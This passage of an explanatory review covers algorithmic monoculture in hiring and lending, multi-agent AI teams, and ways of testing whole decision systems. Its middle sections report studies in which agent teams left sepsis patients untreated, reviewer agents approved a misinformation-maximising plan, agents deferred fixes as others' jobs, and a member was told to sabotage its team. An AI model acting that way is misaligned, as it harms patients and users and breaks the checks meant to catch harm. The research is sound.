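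Given these conditions, however accurate the reviewers are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people if both used reviewers. The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the reviewers. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own reviewer, because it values an independent opinion. The algorithm is then improved until the firm does equally well with either, while its rival still uses the algorithm. If the rival used a reviewer instead, the firm would do better with its own reviewer than it does in either of those cases, because the competition would be weaker. Both firms would therefore do better if both used reviewers than if both used the algorithm, and a tiny further improvement makes them choose the algorithm without closing that gap.

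In the invented example, let h be a reviewer's chance of recognising the outstanding candidate and a the algorithm's. A firm facing a rival with the algorithm prefers to use it too when a/2 is greater than h(2 − a)/2, which simplifies to

a > 2h / (1 + h).

The firms together do worse with the algorithm when a is below h(2 − h). If h is 60%, this harm occurs when a is between 75% and 84%. Below 75%, the firms won't both adopt the algorithm, and above 84%, it improves their hiring. A shared algorithm that is far better than the alternatives therefore does no harm of this kind.

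Whether the conditions hold depends on how evaluators make mistakes. They always hold in the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They fail in another standard model, Plackett-Luce, where a firm hiring second gains nothing from an independent ranking and should always use the most accurate one. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one, total quality is about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire is 0.551 instead of 0.552.

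Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and rankings, the best possible choice of rankings can produce at most twice the total quality that results when each firm chooses for itself. (Raghavan's co-author is Jon Kleinberg.) In the invented example, the best choice is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to keep its reviewer. One of them then hires the outstanding candidate 92% of the time, 1.15 times as often as when both use the algorithm.

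The limit comes from comparing the firms' actual hires with the people they would hire under the best arrangement. When firms choose for themselves, some of those people have already gone to other firms by the time the firm that would have hired them gets its turn. If these people account for at least half the value of the best arrangement, the firms' actual hires, which include them, are worth at least half of it too. If they account for less, the hires each firm could get by switching alone to its ranking in the best arrangement would add up to at least half of that arrangement's value. No firm can gain by switching, so their actual hires must already be worth at least that much.

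This guarantee assumes that no candidate is worse than an empty post and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can be systematically wrong, there may be no limit on the loss. A guarantee that allows half the value to be lost is not very strong, although Kleinberg and colleagues call the result reassuring. The small losses in their worked examples are more reassuring, but those markets are invented.

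### How often everyone fails the same person

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure whether monoculture shuts people out. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent.

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of these applicants will be rejected by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If 2% are actually rejected by all three, the ratio of actual to expected shared rejections is 20. A ratio of 1 means shared rejections are no more common than they would be if mistakes were independent. Three lenders with identical models would all reject the same 10%, for a ratio of 100.

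The division corrects for accuracy, since inaccurate systems often fail the same person by chance. In experiments on census and credit data, Bommasani and colleagues found that training models on the same sample usually produced a higher ratio than training them on separate samples from the same source. The models' accuracy barely changed, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the difference. Building on a shared foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Image models built on the same foundation model shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch.

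Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the same idea to commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as they performed between 2020 and 2022. They compared three systems on each of eleven datasets. Here are three of the datasets, with ratios worked out from the published error rates:

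| Task | Errors by each system | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio | Share of the best system's errors that all three made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 6 | 64% |
| Sentiment of texts | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 | 59% |
| Spoken digits | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.001% | about 200 | 13% |

The systems for spoken digits have by far the highest ratio, although only two recordings in a thousand made all of them fail and they shared the smallest proportion of their errors. The ratio is a good test of whether failures coincide but a poor measure of how much harm they do, so it should be reported with the observed rate. Toups and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for difficulty, which can differ between models and people.

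They also found that improving one system did little for the people whom every system failed. Cases that every system got wrong made up 27% of the errors that an improving system could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct. On one dataset, Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 errors, all in cases that at least one of the other two systems had already got right. This was clear progress by an individual standard, but it left the number of shared failures unchanged.

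Human experts also make the same mistakes as one another. On a set of skin images, board-certified dermatologists agreed with one another, rightly or wrongly, even more than the models did. But only the models' results were more uniform for darker skin than for lighter skin.

### Four million job applications

These studies used test datasets, whereas Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 study follows real applicants from one employer to another. Their data cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as attitude to risk. For each client, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role to train a model to look for applicants who played like them. An applicant who applied to another employer within 330 days kept the same results for most of the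 games.

On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications, which the researchers count as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider those applications further. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. A rough calculation from the average suggests that independent decisions would have produced about 3%. The study's headline figure is that 4% of those who applied to ten positions got no recommendation, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this is about 21 people. The result for four positions is more reliable because it covers over 35,000 applicants.

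The researchers also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models, and each applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions linked to their real applications through other applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent.

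Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers that decide separately will tend to reject some of the same people. The pymetrics data include no measure of ability, and some applicants whom every model rejected may have been unsuitable for the jobs they wanted.

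Language models may have similar effects. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested them on choosing which applicants to interview and reported that 17.3% of applicants were rejected everywhere, compared with 5.6% with base models, which have had only their initial training. It also reported that the same pattern benefited employers and the top applicants.

### The same number of jobs

Raghavan now defends monoculture against many of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) start from the fact that an algorithm doesn't change how many jobs there are. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Even if all the firms use the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one can be hired by another, because once a firm hires its first choice, the runner-up moves to the top of the next firm's list.

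On this view, the pymetrics study measures the wrong outcome. If its models had disagreed more, more people would have reached a human recruiter, but the employers would have hired the same number. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can give applicants practice or encouragement, but doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job.

A shared algorithm also does not necessarily make any particular person more likely to miss out. Suppose two firms, in turn, each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and we know nothing about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. With a shared algorithm, C misses out if it ranks her last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings. With separate algorithms, she misses out if the first firm's algorithm ranks someone else first (four rankings in six) and the second firm's ranks her below the other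 remaining candidate (three in six), which happens in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. Her chance of missing out is one third either way.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that separate algorithms may fail to protect minorities even though 90 algorithms are unlikely to share one prejudice, because people can miss out without coming last on anyone's list. Someone whom every firm ranks second gets nothing if each firm has a different favourite. A shared algorithm would be certain to exclude a whole group if every available algorithm put some group at the bottom, while separate ones might not exclude any group. But if no algorithm did so, separate algorithms could still exclude a whole group by accident, which a shared one could never do.

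A fixed number of jobs could still go to the same people every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate algorithms can be just as unfair in this way. Suppose two firms each have one job, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the following year, A and C get the jobs again and B still has none. With a shared ranking, a complete reversal would move the last-ranked candidate to the top.

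They add that bias may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. The pymetrics study gives this some support. American regulators look for groups whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most favoured group's. Across all positions, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, which is within that limit. When the researchers checked each position separately, the rate for Black applicants fell below the limit, by a statistically significant margin, at 10.6% of positions. This would have been much harder to discover from the files of 156 employers. But pymetrics used hundreds of models, so the advantage came from keeping the records together, which employers could do without sharing an algorithm.

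The argument from fixed numbers doesn't answer one objection. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) imagine a society in which a test at sixteen decides who becomes a warrior, and only warriors live well. Even if the test is accurate, people whose talents lie elsewhere have no other way to succeed. The objection is that too few kinds of ability can lead to a good life, however many jobs there are. Using separate algorithms wouldn't necessarily solve this, because they could all reward the same few abilities, and a shared algorithm could reward many.

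### What separate judgements add

Hedden and Raghavan concede that if a shared algorithm is about as good as each of the separate ones, the separate ones will usually produce better hires. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, where each estimate of a candidate's value had a random error, firms that made separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate of each candidate. Ten firms estimating separately produce ten independent estimates of each candidate instead of one.

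But in the simulation, the best results came from a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's estimate. An average of ten independent estimates has less than a third of the typical error of one, and sharing lets every firm use that average instead of relying only on its own estimate.

The same solution would work for the two firms and the outstanding candidate if evaluators gave scores and only she could get a high one. A combined algorithm could rank candidates by the highest score they received from the two reviewers and the original algorithm. It would miss her only if all three did, which would happen 3.2% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2). One of the firms would hire her the other 96.8% of the time, more often than if each firm used either a reviewer or the original algorithm.

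It is less clear who would pay for the combined version, which needs both reviewers. The firms adopted the algorithm partly to avoid employing them, and each firm would also be paying for judgements that help its rival. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining is always practical, but they expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm that finds good candidates whom everyone else overlooks will profit. This is plausible when new information is valuable and cheap. In the invented example, however, a firm that went back to its reviewer would cut its chance of hiring the outstanding candidate from 40% to 36%.

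They also point out that real alternatives to monoculture are less varied than those in the theory. Hiring managers share prejudices, such as a preference for attractive people, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Language models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes, so buying from several suppliers may add little variety.

### Good options that nobody tries again

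The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling concerns learning over time. If a recruitment site's first few users happen to pass over a good candidate, the site may stop showing her, so nobody finds out how good she is. Similarly, the ten doctors who shared their results all abandoned the better drug after an unlucky start.

One theorem concerns people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. It compares a society where everyone sees the same record with one where separate groups each see only their own. Over a long enough period, the shared record is more likely to leave society unable to tell which option is better. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of getting stuck on the worse option. With one shared record, that is also society's chance. With five separate groups, the chance that all five get stuck is 0.03% (0.2⁵).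 If even one group settles on the better option while others settle on the worse, society will have plenty of evidence about both.

In the theorem, the benefit of separate groups is what an observer could learn by combining all their records. Until someone combines them, each group still has a 20% chance of being stuck, and its members are no better off than before. Separate groups therefore help most when they work apart for a while and then compare results.

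Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that the danger is as great in practice. Large platforms deliberately show some options that look less promising, and users with unusual tastes try others. In hiring, firms can't all employ the same person, so they have to try candidates further down the list. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring, separate judgements still beat an ordinary shared one. A shared judgement that combined everyone's initial information produced much better hires than either, and about as much evidence as separate judgements did about who the best candidates were. The simulation assumed that every firm learns how well every other firm's employees perform, which real firms rarely disclose.

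### Loans, benefits and diagnoses

The argument that monoculture excludes no more people than separate algorithms would depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it fails if each firm hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because separate algorithms would then create more jobs. They don't expect firms to hire this way, and they treat lending as roughly similar, since lenders have a limited amount to lend and a borrower can usually mortgage a house only once.

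This is a fair description of a lender that is short of funds. But a lender that can raise money for anyone it expects to repay the loan approves every applicant above a threshold and has no quota. Suppose this is true of the three lenders that each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. Out of 1,000 such applicants, 100 will get no loan if the lenders share a model, but only one if their mistakes are independent.

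Using different models also helps people who should not get a loan. Suppose three lenders each wrongly accept 10% of bad risks. Out of 1,000 such applicants, 100 will get a loan if the lenders share a model, but 271 will be accepted by at least one lender if the lenders' errors are independent. Whether separate models are better therefore depends on how many applicants are good and bad risks, and on how the harm of a wrongful refusal compares with that of a bad debt.

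The argument from fixed numbers is even weaker for state benefits and medicine, because Universal Credit has no quota of successful claims and a hospital has no fixed number of tumours to find. If every hospital uses the same software and it misses a certain kind of tumour, a second opinion elsewhere won't help the patient, and no other patient gains from the mistake. The case for keeping at least one independent judge is much stronger in these settings than in hiring. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work.

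### What hiring records could show

Hedden and Raghavan call for studies of markets that have moved towards monoculture or away from it. A supplier of hiring software could run a better study by randomly assigning some regions a single shared model and others several different models of equal accuracy. Researchers would follow applicants for a year or two to see who found work, how long it took and how well they performed. Employers would also need to interview a small random sample of the applicants the software rejected, because otherwise nobody would know which rejections were mistakes.

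If people hired in the regions with several models performed better, the loss Kleinberg and Raghavan described in theory would also occur in practice. If just as many people found work in both kinds of region, but the same people kept being rejected where employers shared a model, the critics would be right about exclusion even with a fixed number of jobs. Lenders could run a similar trial by approving a small random share of the applicants they would normally refuse and recording how many repaid.

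Such studies need data that companies have little reason to release. Bommasani and colleagues got their data because pymetrics agreed to share it, and they worry that their findings will discourage other suppliers from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access to such data, as the European Union has done for large social media platforms.

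## Whether teams of AI agents need better members or better rules

Employers and lenders that share an algorithm still make separate decisions, but many companies also use AI models in teams, in which several agents (models with their own roles, tools and instructions) each do part of one task. When a team gets something wrong, the company can switch to a more capable model or change the rules for how the agents divide the work, share information and check the result. Switching models is easier, because tests of individual models help show which one to buy, but it fixes only some of the ways teams fail.

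### How a team loses a requirement

One agent usually acts as manager. It splits the task into smaller jobs and writes instructions for the agents that will do them, so it largely decides what each agent knows at the start.

Suppose the lender uses such a team. One agent correctly reads the income off an applicant's payslip, another correctly adds up the deposits in her bank statement, and a third approves the loan because both figures are high enough. But the employer named on the payslip never paid anything into the account. All three agents followed their instructions, but none had been told to compare the two documents, so the lender accepted a forged payslip.

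*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in the transcripts of teams that wrote software and business proposals. Requirements that the manager left out of an agent's instructions tended to disappear. Reviewers didn't bring them back, because they mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one case, an agent that had written a balanced program for ranking news articles approved a colleague's plan that would have promoted as much misinformation as possible.

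### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured the effect by having a single agent and a team of nine each build a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tested each finished classifier on 100 others, 28 of them sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the researchers told the agents that a missed case was fatal. The classifier was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

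In the team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders couldn't message each other, but they shared a workspace, and any of them could have run the complete program. All nine agents on a team used the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the classifier caught. Working in a team lowered this score most for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. Its team scored about 59 points lower than the single agent, so the team's classifiers missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

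### Diffusion of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) summarises the classic experiment, in which people joined a discussion over headphones and an emergency seemed to occur. The more bystanders there were, the slower and less likely each person was to respond.

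Srinivasan and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their agents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real patient data, whether any noticed that it was leaving sepsis patients untreated, and whether any then tried to fix it. An agent that noticed the harm could also say that the repair was someone else's job, argue that the program didn't need repairing, or do nothing. Sonnet had to support every "yes" with an exact quotation. It also had information about how each run had ended, which may have biased its reading.

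With Mythos Preview, the teams tested the complete program and found harm less often than the single agent did, and they were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. The coders were not disobeying anyone, and keeping to an assigned job is usually good practice, since an agent that rewrites other agents' files without being asked can also do damage.

Across all five models, the single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the team on average. The gap was 18.4 points after controlling for whether any agent tested the program, 16.8 after also controlling for whether one found harm, and 3.9 after also controlling for whether one tried to fix it. The three behaviours account for 84% of the gap statistically, but they may not have caused that much of it. The researchers could choose whether a run used a team, but not whether its agents tested anything. An agent that was more concerned about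 missed patients would probably try harder to fix the program and also write a safer one to begin with.

### A written specification and a safety lead

The table shows how many points some of the remedies added to the ordinary team's safety score. The last row gives the single agent's advantage for comparison.

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
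| Group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Safety specification | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 | 15.9 | −0.6 |
| Specification and lead | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 19.1 | 10.9 |
| Single agent | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Having another coder, a separate reviewer or the manager approve each module did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system did not close the gap, and neither did telling them to report concerns to the manager.

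The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead. Before dividing the task, the manager specified what the whole system had to do to be safe and gave the specification to every coder. It also made one coder the safety lead, responsible for making sure the finished program was safe and allowed to change any file. Having an agent test and repair the program accounted for 76% of the lead's effect but only 6% of the specification's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification instead made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

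Telling eight coders that the team as a whole was responsible for its conclusions worked much less well than giving one of them that responsibility. Palermos argued that such responsibility belongs to the whole team, which may be right about blame.

### Knowledge or priorities

No classifier could have met both goals, because Srinivasan and colleagues deliberately made them incompatible. Treating x of the 100 patients costs a total of 4,000x + 500(100 − x) dollars. To stay within $100,000, a classifier can select at most 14 patients for treatment, so it must miss at least half of the 28 sepsis cases. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

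A low safety score could therefore mean that no agent knew how many patients the program was missing, or that the agents knew and put the budget first. Only the first is a failure of knowledge, and it clearly happened in some cases, because agents noticed untreated sepsis patients in only about 27% of team runs. Priorities mattered too. The specification raised the safety score by about 15 points on average without making agents test more or find more harm, so extra caution was enough to change the result. The step-by-step figures can't separate a lack of knowledge from a difference in priorities, because an attempted fix counted only if an agent had found harm first.

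Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard, reasoning that it shows what a fully informed and aligned decision-maker would do. This is a sensible way to test whether a model's behaviour carries over to a team, but the single agent's balance between cost and lives isn't necessarily the right one. With a budget of $1,500 per patient, a perfect classifier could meet both goals, and cost would be a much weaker reason for missing patients. Repeating the experiment with that budget would show more about what teams fail to find out.

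The explanation also fits a second task less well. The agents had to build a program that recommends popular news articles without spreading misinformation, and the two goals again conflicted. With Mythos Preview, teams scored about three points lower than a single agent, and with the other models they scored 12 to 17 points lower. But differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for only 16% of the average gap, and even that could be due to chance.

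### A small model with good procedures

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tests a small model with good procedures against a larger model without them. In one puzzle, 16 cards held clues to which of 12 answers was correct, for example that it was neither K nor E. No agent saw enough cards to solve the puzzle alone. The procedure decided which agent saw which cards, checked each agent's report against its cards, and put the valid reports in one table for a final agent to read. With the same number of calls to each model, Llama 3.1 8B with this procedure was right 58 percentage points more often than Llama 3.3 70B without it, though the larger model is almost nine times its size.

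Much of this advantage follows from the design, since no model can reason from clues that never reach it. Han's variations are more informative, because they show that a procedure is worth little if it fails to bring the clues together:

| How the small model's agents received the cards | Decisive clues covered | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents with two cards each | 36% | 26% |
| Three agents with four cards each | 76% | 96% |
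| Four agents with four cards each, none repeated | 100% | 100% |

Other tests examined how a team should decide which reports to believe. In one, several reports repeated the same mistake, so the larger model gained little from rereading them or voting. The small model improved by 68 points when a procedure checked each report against the original record. In another, a report had the correct format but contradicted the card it came from. Checking reports against the cards gave the right answer 50 points more often than checking only their format. Judge Wingate's rule that clerks must attach printed copies of cited cases similarly allows claims to be checked against their sources.

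Han also simulated reporters who gained by misreporting. Auditing 10% of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, which was better than giving unaudited reporters more accurate information. But if the auditors couldn't recognise a false report, penalties made no difference at any of the four levels Han tried. It is unclear how far these results apply to real AI agents, because when Han gave two language models the chance to misreport, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions.

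### Whether the most influential agents are the most reliable

A team's rules also affect whose opinion counts most. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) gave agents different amounts of influence and let them discuss problems over several rounds. For each group, they calculated the correlation between the agents' rankings by influence and by separately measured competence. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows the change in each group's accuracy or success rate through discussion, in percentage points.

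| Most influential agents | Correlation | School mathematics | Academic questions | Graduate-level science | Simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most competent | 0.58 | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +3.9 |
| Chosen regardless of competence | 0.04 | −1.1 | −1.9 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| The least competent | −0.51 | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

Influence was about equally concentrated in the best and worst groups, so hierarchy was not harmful in itself. Mixing different models and styles of reasoning without such a hierarchy gained two points at most. The effects were fairly small throughout, and close to zero on graduate-level science.

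Das and Roy traced the losses to how agents weighed evidence. Agents generally accepted strong, correct evidence whoever presented it, but they were much more likely to accept weak or incorrect evidence from a high-status agent. A rule that made them discount status when it conflicted with the evidence reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

A rule that gives the most reliable agents the most influence requires the designer to know which agents those are. The designer has to test agents individually to find out, so this collective rule depends on good individual standards.

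Telling a team of AI agents which member is the expert may not be enough for the team to do as well as that expert. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, asked teams of four agents to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck, and gave one agent the expert reasoning behind the official answer. The teams did substantially worse than that agent would have done alone, even when they knew which agent was the expert. The other agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and their own. Human teams usually match their best member once they know who it is.

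On five tests of knowledge and reasoning, teams of more capable models fell short of their best member by 6% to 41% in relative terms. Pappu and colleagues defined the best member separately for each question as the model that did best on it, so luck may explain some of the gap.

Compromise had the advantage that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage. A rule that let the expert decide would make better use of the expert's knowledge, as in Goldman's weather bureau, but the team would lose this protection if it picked the wrong expert.

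### Facts that each agent holds separately

Agents can also fail to tell each other what they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, used a type of puzzle that psychologists developed for human groups. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, that both towns are well prepared, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't:

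- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill and its driveway.

Across 65 such puzzles and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The groups tended to reach early agreement on whatever the shared facts suggested. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Human groups also had trouble. On three of the puzzles, they were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

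Changing the rules restored most of the lost accuracy. On 18 of the puzzles, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% when every agent had to reveal everything it knew at the start. It rose to 80% under a milder rule that had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. Merely asking agents to share everything worked less well, raising accuracy to only 46.7% on three of the puzzles.

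Revealing everything is practical when each agent has a handful of facts, but real agents may have hundreds of pages. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on problems from real legal, financial, medical and software material. Success fell by 22.9 points when the essential facts were divided among several agents instead of all given to one model, and by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find those facts in documents. Irrelevant messages could also greatly reduce success. On a set of tax problems where some agents had no essential facts, success was 69.9% when those agents had no documents to read, but 21.2% when they had documents and reported on them. Removing their messages before the final decision brought success back to 68.9%.

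Agents can also share the wrong kind of information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent should estimate a 50% chance that the company delivered the right one, whatever connector the agent has seen. Although these estimates are perfectly calibrated, the agents learn nothing by exchanging only them. They can find out whether the delivery was correct by telling each other the connector types.

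Chu and Shen measure the information missing from a set of reports as the uncertainty that remains given the reports, minus the uncertainty that would remain given all the evidence. Here the reports leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the full evidence would leave none, so the reports omit 1 bit, which is all there was to know. On 60 similar problems, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers, while passing on the underlying facts gave 60.

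Probabilities are enough when the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth. Suppose a fault had a 50% chance beforehand, and two sensors that are each right 70% of the time both indicate one. The odds of a fault are 7 to 3 based on either report alone. Multiplying the odds from the two reports gives 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84%.

### Where a stronger model is enough

Better reasoning helps when a model already has the information it needs. Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compressed code, and it answered 22 of 25 questions about the table correctly. It answered all 25 when allowed eight times as much reasoning.

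Stronger models can also make some procedures unnecessary. Han tested three newer models on tasks where the procedure only reorganised information the model could work out for itself, such as which of several records was the latest. DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited greatly from the procedures and Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited somewhat, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did just as well without them. Each condition had only ten runs, but the result makes sense. A company that upgrades its model should check which of its old rules still help.

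Whether a stronger model will help is harder to predict when agents divide the work. Shen and colleagues found that replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents on an earlier version of the sepsis task, but left it unchanged on news recommendation. Srinivasan and colleagues tested three later models and found large gaps on the sepsis task again, although their teams worked under somewhat different rules.

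Programming tests also suggest that team structure still matters with better models. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that pairs of agents using models such as GPT-5 completed 25% of tasks, about half the success rate of one agent doing all the work. According to *Relic* (2026), two equal partners again did worse than one agent in later runs with GPT-5.5, but a team with a lead agent and a shared record of its progress did better.

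No single structure works best everywhere. In *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026), teams that ranked families of materials did better with a coordinator than when agents took turns. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports the opposite for three strong models on other tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams with a coordinator did better on one web-research test when strong models were used as workers rather than as the coordinator.

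Developers may also be able to train better team members. Park and colleagues trained a small model in teams, rewarding it only for the quality of the final decision. Its average score on financial questions for teams of four rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, although it had trained on financial questions only in teams of two or three. But when they trained a coordinator and its team on commercial contracts, scores on merger agreements hardly changed.

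Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two GPT models, so the safety lead may matter less for other developers' models. It is also unclear how well a safety lead works in a team of different models. In the sepsis experiment, the lead used the same model as the coders whose work it checked, and language models tend to overlook the mistakes they would make themselves. A lead from another developer might catch more mistakes, but most evidence on panels of models suggests the improvement would be modest.

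## How failures of a whole system are found and traced

Adding a safety lead or a second model is useful only if it catches mistakes that would otherwise get through. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a system can fail in ways that its agents don't, so testing each member of a team separately can't show whether this happens. An organisation has to examine the whole system and decide beforehand what would count as a mistake.

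### What to measure first

The organisation should write down which decision it is judging and how anyone will later learn whether that decision was right. The MASAI trial, for example, used cancers diagnosed between screenings as its main outcome. A lender can count an approval as right if the borrower repays, but it needs another test for refusals, such as lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Writing this down exposes disagreements about what the system is for, but it does not prevent the organisation from choosing a bad measure, such as using past spending to represent illness.

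The organisation should then test each part alone, and the whole system, on the same cases. For the lender, that means comparing the model's verdicts, the reviewers' verdicts without the model, their joint verdicts, and the outcomes after appeals. The comparison shows at which stage the system gains or loses accuracy, but not why. If the organisation treats its own final decisions as correct, it will also miss every error that remains in them.

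The next step is to measure shared errors. The effective number of votes shows how much evidence the agreement of several judges provides, and the ratio of actual to expected shared failures shows whether failures keep falling on the same people. Both require a sample of cases with known answers, and neither can detect a mistake that is also in the answer key.

### Inserting known errors

An organisation can learn what its checks catch by inserting errors on purpose. Suppose the lender adds 100 fictitious applications to its reviewers' queue, all written to be genuine but marked as forged by the model. The first reviewer clears 70 of them. A second reviewer, who clears 70% of such files when she sees them first, examines the other 30 and clears only six. If these had been real applications, the lender would have wrongly refused 24 of them. With two independent checks, it would have refused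 about nine (30% of 30). Either the reviewers make the same mistakes or the remaining files were harder. Either way, the second check corrects far fewer of the remaining errors than the second reviewer's 70% success rate suggests.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test for people whose AI advice gets worse. The tester measures performance before the change, q₀, and performance at several points afterwards, q. The score is

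1 − the average of (1 − q/q₀),

where any period in which people do better than before counts as no loss. A score of 1 means that they kept all of their earlier performance.

In a chess experiment that Liu re-analysed, the advice went from being right 80% of the time to 20% after 20 trials. People chose the better move in 69.6% of trials just before the change, in 20.8% of the five trials after it and in 32.8% of the next five. They therefore kept 30% and then 47% of their earlier performance, for a score of 0.385. The moves they picked before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline, which suggests that the advice caused the drop.

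In two other experiments, five of 24 suggestions were wrong. On those five, people judging art were right 51.2% of the time before seeing the suggestion and 34% afterwards. People with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology went from 51% to 43.9%. But the people who did best when suggestions about art were wrong tended to do worse when they were right. A reviewer who ignored the model would get the top score on a test made up only of inserted errors, so Liu recommends also reporting how people do when the suggestions are right.

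People's accuracy before they see advice matters too. In a trip-planning experiment, accuracy with wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% depending on the task, but most of that difference existed before people saw any advice. The range therefore overstates how much more vulnerable to bad advice some tasks made people.

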